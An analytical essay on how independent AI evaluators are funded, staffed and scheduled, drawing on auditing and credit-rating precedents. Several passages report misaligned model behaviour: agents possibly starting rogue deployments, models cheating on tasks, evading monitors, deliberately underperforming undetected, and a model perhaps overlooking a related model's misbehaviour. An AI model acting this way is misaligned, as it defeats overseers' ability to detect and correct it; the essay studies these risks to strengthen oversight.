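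Free tokens from a lab let an evaluator run many more attempts at a hard task. They don't cover a team's wages while it waits for a model, and the lab can withdraw them after a report it dislikes. An evaluator with other funds could avoid the risk of losing them by buying access to public models at the normal price, but only the lab can provide access to an unreleased model.

### Fees from the lab

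Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture's press release describes the same sums more broadly, as investment in AI safety. Anthropic could count much of its spending on its own safety staff under that description, so outsiders can't tell how much of the combined $2 billion will pay for evaluators.

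A fee can get work started quickly, and a large consulting firm can handle idle staff time better than METR can. Accenture has about 799,000 employees and thousands of clients, so an engineer with no work from Anthropic may be able to work for another client. This helps less with specialists whom few other clients need, such as those who study how models behave when a task looks like a test.

Accenture also doesn't need the money. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole billion in fees, the yearly income would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But it has other business at stake. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, and had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. A damaging report from Faculty could make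 those consultants' work harder to sell.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares such arrangements to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. It argues that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was an enormous client for the partners who ran the account. Accenture's size is therefore only partly reassuring, because the people who would have to give Anthropic bad news may depend on the contract for their jobs.

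A developer that pays outsiders to build benchmarks has less chance to influence the results than one that pays for a verdict on its own model, because other researchers can inspect a finished benchmark and run it on a rival's model. Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that Anthropic offered such funding in July 2024 and said that demand for good evaluations was outpacing supply. A developer that funds benchmarks can still influence which dangers anyone measures.

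Labs pay fees only for tests they want. An evaluator that depends on these fees earns less when model launches slow down, unless a lab pays a retainer to keep it available. A retainer covers idle time but ties the waiting team to that lab.

### Investors' capital

Vals AI, a benchmark company, raised $40 million in August 2026 at a $400 million valuation, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. With an earlier $5 million round, Vals AI has raised $45 million in total, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. The company said its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025.

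Investors will pay for staff who have too little to do, as long as they expect sales to catch up. Their capital is therefore well suited to rapid growth but poorly suited to keeping spare teams permanently. They also have to see a market much larger than safety tests for a handful of labs. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026), Andreessen Horowitz's announcement, presents the main question for most users as whether AI is getting better at what they need it to do. Businesses will pay to find out. Far fewer customers will pay to learn whether a lab's internal agents could evade its monitoring, because the harm would fall mostly on other people.

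Ownership also creates conflicts of interest. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both a company that tests models and a lab, xAI, as part of the lab's $6 billion round of May 2024.

Goodfire also has investors, including one frontier lab. Anthropic participated in the $50 million round, led by Menlo Ventures, that Goodfire announced in April 2025. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on a company they evaluate, and a lab owning part of an evaluator raises a similar concern. A small stake may give Anthropic no influence over Goodfire's work. But Goodfire now has deep access to OpenAI's internal models, and OpenAI has reason to be careful about what it shows a company in which its closest rival has invested.

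Apollo Research has investors and sells monitoring tools as well as tests. Part of its work at OpenAI is to judge how well monitors could detect subversion. A finding that labs' own monitors are weak could help Apollo sell its tools. Its separate sales team and independent directors reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it.

Transluce is a nonprofit, so it can't sell shares and has to rely on gifts, grants and paid work. It doesn't have to produce a return for investors, but it also can't raise $40 million on the promise of future sales, as Vals AI did.

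### Government contracts and pooled funding

Governments already supply a little of METR's income. Its supporters include UK AISI, and it has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office to support the office's methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. METR calls the contract a small part of its income.

A government can pay evaluators to stay available between jobs, just as it keeps fire crews and accident investigators on salary between emergencies. Few taxpayers consider that wasteful. But under ordinary procurement, an official usually buys a specified piece of work due by a set date. A contract for eight evaluations a year gives an evaluator little reason to keep a team free for a ninth. Governments also have their own interests. One that wants its country's labs to lead the world may not welcome a report that would delay a launch, and a new administration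 can cancel the contract.

In pooled funding, several payers give money to a separate body, which distributes it among evaluators. METR already receives grants from pooled donor funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's. A pool that labs would pay into is more contested. Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, as it had argued in a policy framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans different arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR and other nonprofits would use their own money.

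A pool can pay for evaluators' idle time because each lab's contribution needn't depend on how many tests it orders. It could also pay for a test that a particular lab would rather avoid. But labs could still exert influence through the body that distributes the money. If they appoint its board or can stop contributing whenever they like, they have as much influence as before, only indirectly.

Koivula and Tlaie take their model from the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect steam boilers. Industry paid for its own inspectors, and the system worked well. The association also insured the boilers, so its members shared a financial interest in finding cracked ones. But frontier labs don't insure each other. If one lab's model causes a disaster, the others might suffer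 from new regulation or lost public trust, but they might also gain its customers.

### When the lab chooses its evaluator

The size of an evaluator's fee matters more because labs can currently take their business elsewhere. Reuters reports that experts are concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the issue goes beyond whether an auditor gets paid. He asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" if it published an unfavourable report.

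An evaluator that takes no fee faces a similar threat, because a lab can choose not to invite it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and went ahead.

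Donations therefore solve only part of the problem. An evaluator would be much freer to publish if someone other than the lab chose it, paid it and guaranteed its access. In another industry, economists have tested having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which about half of 473 plants were randomly assigned to a system where they no longer chose or paid their auditor.

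In the control group, each plant went on choosing its auditor and paying a fee that the two had agreed. In the treatment group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
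- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The researchers also had technicians take their own measurements at control plants to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent firms.

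The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the control group, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because a more accurate report is of little use if nobody acts on it.

The Gujarat experiment can't show which change caused the result, since auditors got nearly all of the changes at once. Payment from a pool might achieve little without the repeat measurements, so the experiment doesn't prove that pooled funding alone makes evaluators honest.

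AI evaluation lacks several things that helped in Gujarat. A technician who repeats a particulate measurement knows what a correct answer looks like. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a second evaluator could honestly reach a different answer. A rule that punished disagreement would teach evaluators to report whatever they expected their colleagues to find. Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions. For example, a second team could check whether the first had correctly labelled a sample of transcripts.

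Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but an AI lab might be assigned an evaluator that specialises in biology when its model's main danger is hacking. With five labs and perhaps three suitable evaluators, the assignment wouldn't be very random anyway. Most importantly, Gujarat's plants had to admit an auditor, and the regulator could shut them down. An AI lab can refuse an evaluator it dislikes unless the law requires it to give access.

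### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, the main American agencies sold their ratings to investors. Then they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could copy a rating without paying for it. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, since anyone can read a published safety report for free.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, and the gap gives some evidence of how the change affected ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to match. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those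 expected to bring in larger fees.

The best-known failure involved bonds backed by American mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to study the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuer fees were one cause, but the agencies also used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

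Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained business, the ratings from the two older agencies went up and predicted defaults less well. An issuer with more agencies to choose from can more easily find a generous one. A lab could likewise look for a generous evaluator, so having more evaluators would require some limit on the lab's freedom to choose among them.

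The comparison with credit ratings understates the problem for AI in two respects. Many investors could buy only bonds with a good rating, so an issuer that disliked one agency still had to satisfy another, whereas a lab that dislikes every evaluator can release its model without an evaluation. Investors also learned from defaults within a few years which ratings had been wrong. A poor judgement about a rare AI catastrophe could go unnoticed for a long time, so concern for their reputation gives evaluators only a weak reason to be careful.

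The comparison with credit rating agencies is unfair to evaluators in other respects. Moody's had shareholders and earned large profits from mortgage ratings, while METR takes no fees and would lose no income by criticising a lab. The agencies' record is a better warning about Accenture, Apollo Research and future paid evaluators.

### The yearly cost of ten teams

The budget below estimates how much labs would have to pay into a pool to fund an evaluator with ten teams of four people. In the queueing example, seven launches a month kept an average of 4.9 teams busy, and an evaluator with ten teams could start nearly every test immediately. The budget uses the middle of METR's advertised salary range for evaluation staff. METR has about two operations staff for every nine technical staff, so the budget includes nine operations staff for the 40 technical staff, plus three managers. The other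 numbers are rough assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 40 × $394,500 | $15.8 million |
| Operations staff and managers | 12 × $200,000 | $2.4 million |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 25% of salaries | $4.5 million |
| Computing, at full price | 84 tests × $100,000 | $8.4 million |
| New tasks and human baselines | assumed | $3.0 million |
| Offices, security, lawyers, insurance | assumed | $4.0 million |
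| Total | | $38.1 million |

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI shared this cost equally, each would pay about $7.6 million a year. A lab that had raised $10 billion would spend less than 0.1% of that sum each year. If Anthropic does spend $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, that amount would pay for five such evaluators.

The example budget seems to be of the right order of magnitude, judging by METR's figures. In late 2025, METR wrote that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. The example comes to about $743,000 per evaluator without computing, which METR mostly gets free. At that rate, $15 million would support 20 evaluators, about midway between the sizes of METR's technical team in early 2025 and late 2026.

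Teams of six, like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, would raise the total to only about $48 million, or $9.6 million per lab.

The evaluators would spend just under half of their time on launches. The rest would cost about $10 million a year in salaries and benefits, or $2 million for each of the five labs. The labs would pay this to avoid queueing for evaluations, though the evaluators could use much of the spare time to build new tasks.

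The same budget shows why fees per test are a poor way to pay for readiness. At 84 tests a year, the evaluator would have to charge about $454,000 a test to cover its costs. If launches fell to 60, it would save $2.4 million in computing but lose nearly $11 million in fees, leaving a shortfall of about $8.5 million. It would probably lay off staff and then have too few when launches picked up.

If each lab brings in a fifth of the fees and one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses $7.6 million and saves about $1.7 million in computing. The $5.9 million gap equals the pay and benefits of 12 of its 40 evaluators. Even without a threat from the lab, the evaluator's managers could have those 12 people in mind when they edit the next report. With a compulsory levy, the evaluator would lose no income because of a harsh report.

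A voluntary pool is weaker because a lab could stop paying and still read every published report. If one of the five labs left, the other four would owe about $9.5 million each. Equal shares would also be hard on a newcomer with little revenue. Basing shares on revenue or on the computing power used for training would be fairer, but it would give the largest payer more influence if it threatened to leave. Charging per launch would be a mistake because it would give labs a reason to call a new model a minor update.

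### Whether money or talent is the problem

Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Business Standard reports that Beth Barnes of METR instead sees the problem as finding people.

Venkatasubramanian and Barnes disagree less than their statements suggest. Venkatasubramanian was asking who will pay evaluators and whether the field has a viable business model, while Barnes was describing METR's unusually successful fundraising. Most evaluators can't raise $71 million in six months, and METR's donors might not give that much again next year.

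Barnes seems mostly right about METR in 2026. The funding committed to it would cover the ten-team budget for almost two years, but it has only 27 of the 40 evaluators in that budget, and many of those 27 are busy with research or embedded work. More money this month wouldn't produce someone experienced in reading training evidence by the end of the year.

Still, METR credited its hires in the first half of 2026 to generous donors as well as to strong interest from candidates. Money could also do more for hiring than METR has tried so far. Doubling the pay of all 40 evaluators in the example, to make up for the shares that METR doesn't offer, would bring the total to about $58 million, or $11.6 million per lab. The extra $4 million per lab is a small price for removing one of the main reasons people decide against moving to an evaluator.

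If an evaluator offered such pay and still couldn't fill its posts, the case that talent is the real limit would be much stronger. Some recruits would come from other evaluators, which would help the employer but do little for the field. The offer would also have to last, because a researcher who gives up a lab job wants to know that the new one will exist in five years. A levy would make that more credible than a run of good fundraising would. Even then, new staff would take most of a year to become fully useful, so evaluators will have to handle the next few launches with roughly the staff they already have.

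## Ways to cover more labs with the same staff

Until new staff are trained, an evaluator can cover more labs only by spending fewer hours on each or by timing those hours better. Both approaches carry some risk of missing a problem that a slower evaluation would have found.

### Company-wide assessments at set intervals

A company-wide assessment covers a lab's models as a whole and how the lab uses and monitors them. The evaluator can schedule it months ahead because it isn't tied to a launch. The main example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered twice as many labs as the pre-deployment tests that METR lists for 2026, which covered only Anthropic and OpenAI.

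The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast capabilities were improving. Besides running benchmarks, METR set the models eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to mimic sunlight. It then asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

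METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what confidential information it could reveal, and then wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible, though not highly robust ones, and expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

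METR published the report on 19 May, 13 weeks after the assessment period began and nine weeks after it ended. Preparation took longer. METR had described its plan for periodic assessments in November 2025, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it structure and negotiate the agreements. A second round with the same companies should need less preparation.

METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. A launch test reveals little about whether a lab would notice an agent doing harm inside the company. METR also wrote that the breadth of its evidence let it put an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

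In the earlier queueing example, an average of 4.9 teams were busy, but the evaluator needed eight to keep the mean wait to a day. If it could choose the date of every job, five teams could do the same work one job after another, which would free 12 people.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose METR repeated the assessment every six months and took 13 weeks each time. If a dangerous change occurred at a random point between the start of one round and the next, the wait for the next round would average about three months. The public would therefore read about the change roughly six months after it occurred, though the company could learn of it sooner from the private report it receives.

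A company-wide assessment also can't replace every launch test. METR's pilot covered rogue deployments, and it would not have shown whether a new product's filters stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. Someone still has to test those filters in the version the public will use.

Working with four companies at once also makes it hard to study each one in depth. METR had tested monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had proposed. METR's next listed exercise ran from August to October 2026, the same months as its study of AI research at Anthropic. For that study, METR interviewed about 15 staff and wrote a report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting data. Studying every lab this closely twice a year would use up the hours that scheduling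 had saved, and the labs would also have to give up some of their best people's time.

### Reviewing a lab's own risk report

An evaluator can save more time by checking a lab's own assessment instead of writing one. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of the 186-page August 2026 edition, on misalignment and on automated research.

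The table shows how long readers waited for METR's opinion on this report and earlier ones. For the February report, the count begins on the day METR officially started its review.

| Anthropic's report | Starting date | METR's review | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, summer 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
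| February 2026 report, automated research | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August 2026 report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

If Anthropic publishes its next report after three months, the last of these reviews will have come out about a week before it. The August report described the situation up to 15 July, so the information was just over 16 weeks old by the time of that review. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

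Adding reviewers might not shorten the wait for a published review by much. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days. The two sides then exchanged drafts, METR prepared a second version that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, and Anthropic completed its publication review, which together took another 44 days. METR could have shortened the wait by publishing its main disagreements first, though Anthropic could veto anything METR wanted to publish about the report.

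A lab can also hold its report back until the review is ready. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's findings together with METR's review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. This gives readers both at once but may delay the lab's own findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

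Reviews improve the reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 12 issues, compared with 23 in an earlier version. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues in the meantime, which made the review a good use of a few reviewers' time.

The weakness is that the lab chooses most of the evidence. The February report's case on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence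 that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it couldn't check.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. So the review took little labour partly because METR had already tested the model. An evaluator that gave up testing to review more reports would gradually lose the independent evidence that makes its reviews useful.

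METR became more critical after it later saw more of Anthropic's internal evidence. In November it compared the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. METR also wrote that its understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

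Reviewers who only read a lab's report also can't find problems the lab doesn't know about. A Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. An internal setting had switched off the filters and the logs, and Anthropic's February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, but even a careful reviewer would have found nothing in the text about the gap, while someone testing the platforms directly might have discovered it in an afternoon.

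An evaluator can reduce a lab's control over the evidence by sending every lab the same questions. For the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions its argument depended on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. A fixed list takes little time to send, and a refusal to answer is informative, but the method is much less effective if a lab answers falsely.

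### Shared software and standards

Evaluators repeat a lot of each other's work when they connect models, write up tests and negotiate access. Two free software tools and two written standards remove some of this repetition.

In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. It has a common format for the questions or tasks, the method the model uses to attempt them, and the scoring rules. It also connects to the main labs' models and records each run in a standard log. An evaluator can run a task written in this format on another lab's model with few changes, and other evaluators can run it without rebuilding it.

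Hawk is METR's cloud platform for running thousands of evaluation attempts at once. It starts the machines, keeps them isolated and collects the results. METR released Hawk as open-source software in the first half of 2026 and says at least one government unit uses it. Smaller evaluators can use it instead of building their own system, though they still need someone who can operate it.

STREAM is a standard for what a company should disclose to show that its evaluations were rigorous. It currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. The disclosures include how the company built and scored a test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same test. If labs followed it, reviewers would spend less time asking for missing facts. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about one sabotage report, and under a good disclosure standard the company could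 answer some of those in advance.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that recommends at least 20 business days for many independent evaluations, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. An evaluator and a lab can start from AEF-1 instead of negotiating every term of their contract from scratch, though the lab doesn't have to accept its terms.

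These tools save a useful but limited amount of labour. Suppose an engineer needs three days to connect each new model to an evaluator's software, and shared software cuts this to half a day. Over 84 launches a year, the evaluator would save 210 working days, or about one full-time engineer. Its analysts would still spend almost as long deciding whether a failure reflects the model or the test.

Sharing human baselines could save more staff time. In the earlier example, baselines for 20 long tasks took 60 person-weeks, so three evaluators that split the work and shared the results would spend 20 person-weeks each. However, a task is more likely to leak into a model's training data when more organisations hold it, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answer.

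Evaluators that share software also share its bugs. If the scoring code wrongly marks some correct answers as failures, every evaluator using it will underestimate the same model, and their agreement will look like confirmation. When METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026, it could measure the effect on its results because it had two systems to compare. At least one evaluator should keep a separate system for such checks, even though that looks wasteful most of the time.

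### Full tests only where something has changed

Labs release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones. An evaluator can give each new model a short check and save the full test for models whose abilities, safeguards or use have changed significantly.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 defined a "scope of applicability", the kinds of future models to which its conclusions would still apply. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within this scope, based partly on confidential information about how the two models differed. METR therefore didn't need to review a whole new argument for Opus 4.1.

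The following example illustrates how much time this could save and what it would risk. It uses the 84 launches a year from earlier sections, along with the full test that takes four people three weeks, or 480 hours. The other figures are invented, including the 40 hours assumed for a short check.

- Of the 84 models, 20 have changed in a way that matters and 64 have not.
- The short check correctly flags 18 of the 20 changed models and misses two.
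- It also wrongly flags eight of the 64 unchanged models.

The evaluator would run 26 full tests. Its total is

84 × 40 + 26 × 480 = 15,840 hours

compared with 84 × 480 = 40,320 hours if it tested everything. It saves 24,480 hours, or 61%, which is roughly what 13 people work in a year. Waits would also shrink. The full tests would keep an average of 1.5 teams busy instead of 4.9, and by the earlier formula four teams would have a mean wait of about 16 hours. The evaluator would need about two more people for the short checks, or 18 in all, whereas eight teams have 32.

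The check misses two of the 20 changed models each year, and those two are released without a full test. If it caught only 14, the evaluator would run four fewer full tests and save another 1,920 hours. A manager who counts only hours would therefore think a poor check is more efficient than a good one. To find out how many changed models the check misses, the evaluator has to run full tests on some of the models that passed it.

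Even that gives limited protection. In the example, 58 models pass the check, two of them wrongly. If the evaluator fully tests six of the 58, chosen at random, it has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. It would need several years of such tests to estimate the failure rate well, and by then the models would be very different.

An evaluator can guard against gradual change more easily, by comparing each new model with the last one it fully tested. Suppose it runs a full test only when the score rises by at least 15%, and each release scores 10% higher than its predecessor. The second release would trigger a full test because it would score 21% higher than the last fully tested model. If the evaluator compared each release only with its predecessor, even the fifth would not trigger one, despite scoring 61% higher than the last fully tested model.

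A change in use is harder to notice because it needn't involve a new model. A lab could give an existing model more permissions on its internal systems, or put it in charge of work that people used to check. Safeguards can also change without a launch, as they did when Anthropic's filters failed. Sorting by need therefore depends on whether labs report such changes promptly and whether someone can verify that they do.

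### AI models as testers and readers

Evaluators already use AI models for part of their work, and models are most useful when a person can quickly check the result. METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. An evaluator could therefore have an agent repair its test software after a lab changes how evaluators connect to its model, since a person can quickly see whether the repaired version runs. The agents did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, and METR still can't leave the design of its evaluations to them.

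Evaluators can save the most staff time on reading transcripts. In the earlier example, people needed 228 hours to read an evaluation's 1,368 transcripts. If a model picked out 10% for people to read, and they also read a random 5% of the rest, the reading would take about 33 hours.

AI review has worked in practice, at least for obvious misbehaviour. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

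Experience in 2026 was more mixed. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen conversations from the 11 months when its bioweapons filters were off, looking for misuse. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and that 62 were read closely. Anthropic found no clearly malicious use. There were 133 million conversations, too many for people to read, so the only alternative to using an AI was to leave them unread.

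But it is very hard to know how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Suppose people read 3,000 random conversations that it had not flagged, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each, and found no dangerous ones. By a standard rule of thumb, when *n* random cases contain no problem, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/n. Here that limit is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 133,000 dangerous conversations. So random checks can show only that an AI reader isn't missing a common problem.

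The agents in the Hugging Face investigation often went wrong, but their job was much less routine than screening for a known kind of misuse, because nobody could specify in advance what they should look for.

An evaluator can limit the damage from such errors by having people read every transcript from the most important tasks. The five longest tasks in METR's suite, which matter most to its estimates, would produce 30 transcripts at six runs each. People could spend an hour on each of these and leave most of the other 1,338 to a model.

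How well an AI reader works also depends on which model's transcripts it is reading. METR (2026) gave agents a software task and a side task, and had another model look for signs of the side task. How often the monitor succeeded depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR had reported in late 2025 that models able to do longer tasks were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. An evaluator testing the most capable model can't use a stronger one to read its transcripts, so AI readers may be least reliable for the models whose evaluation matters most.

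Evaluators could have the new model check itself, or use a close relative from the same lab, but similar models probably have similar blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If the second also misses 80% of what the first missed, they will together miss 8%, so the second reviewer adds little. A model that was secretly working against its developers might also have a reason to overlook the same behaviour in related models.

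Anthropic tried a version of this with its August report, giving Mythos 5 access to internal documents and having it assess the report's honesty. Mythos 5 rated the report as mostly candid but identified three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a system for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published these useful findings with the report instead of two months later. But Anthropic trained the reviewer and controlled which documents it could see, so outsiders can't treat this as an independent review.

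An outside evaluator could have a rival lab's model read the transcripts, so that the models involved are less likely to make the same mistakes. This would often mean sending one lab's secrets to a competitor's servers, which few labs would permit. The evaluator could instead keep the transcripts private by running an openly available model on its own machines. Such models are usually weaker than the ones under test, so people would have to read more of the transcripts.

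## How to avoid relying on one evaluator

An evaluator that covers more labs with the same staff also becomes harder to replace. If it makes a mistake, suffers a break-in or falls out with a lab, more models lack a reliable outside test. The harm depends on how many other organisations already test for the same risk.

### Which evaluators test for which risk

Labs name their outside evaluators in system cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is among the most detailed. The table draws on that card, other labs' cards and statements, and tests described in earlier sections. It leaves out Google and xAI, and the labs may have used other testers for smaller jobs.

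| Risk | Outside evaluators, with 2026 models they tested | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio (GPT-6 Astra); CAISI (GPT-5.5) | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Meta's Muse Spark); UK AISI (GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5); CAISI (GPT-5.5) | 3 |
| Misaligned behaviour | UK AISI (Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra); Apollo Research (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 |
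| Evading monitors | UK AISI (GPT-6 Astra) | 1 |
| Automating AI research | METR (Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5) | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra) | 1 |

Any single model has fewer outside evaluators than these totals suggest. Three evaluators tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, according to OpenAI, but only Irregular tested those of Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had two outside evaluators for misaligned behaviour, one each for biology, cyber abilities, evading monitors and prompt injection, and none for automating AI research. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Opus 5 in-house, and UK AISI tested the model's cyber abilities and alignment.

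METR is the most important case of reliance on one evaluator. Anthropic relied on METR's outside testing to support its conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below human engineers at AI research, and METR also evaluated Sol and Opus 5.5. Anthropic named a second outside tester of Opus 5.5, Frontier Design, so METR may not be entirely alone. But no other evaluator has published comparable work on this risk at several labs.

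### What goes wrong when one organisation carries a risk alone

When the only evaluator runs out of time, some questions go unanswered. UK AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a skilled person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. This matters because monitoring systems depend heavily on reading a model's reasoning. But UK AISI could not complete its agentic tests, which would have shown more about whether Astra could get past a monitor while carrying out a task. It therefore made no claim about how well monitoring works on Astra overall. OpenAI ran such tests itself, and the public knows about some of the bad results only because OpenAI chose to publish them. One was that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

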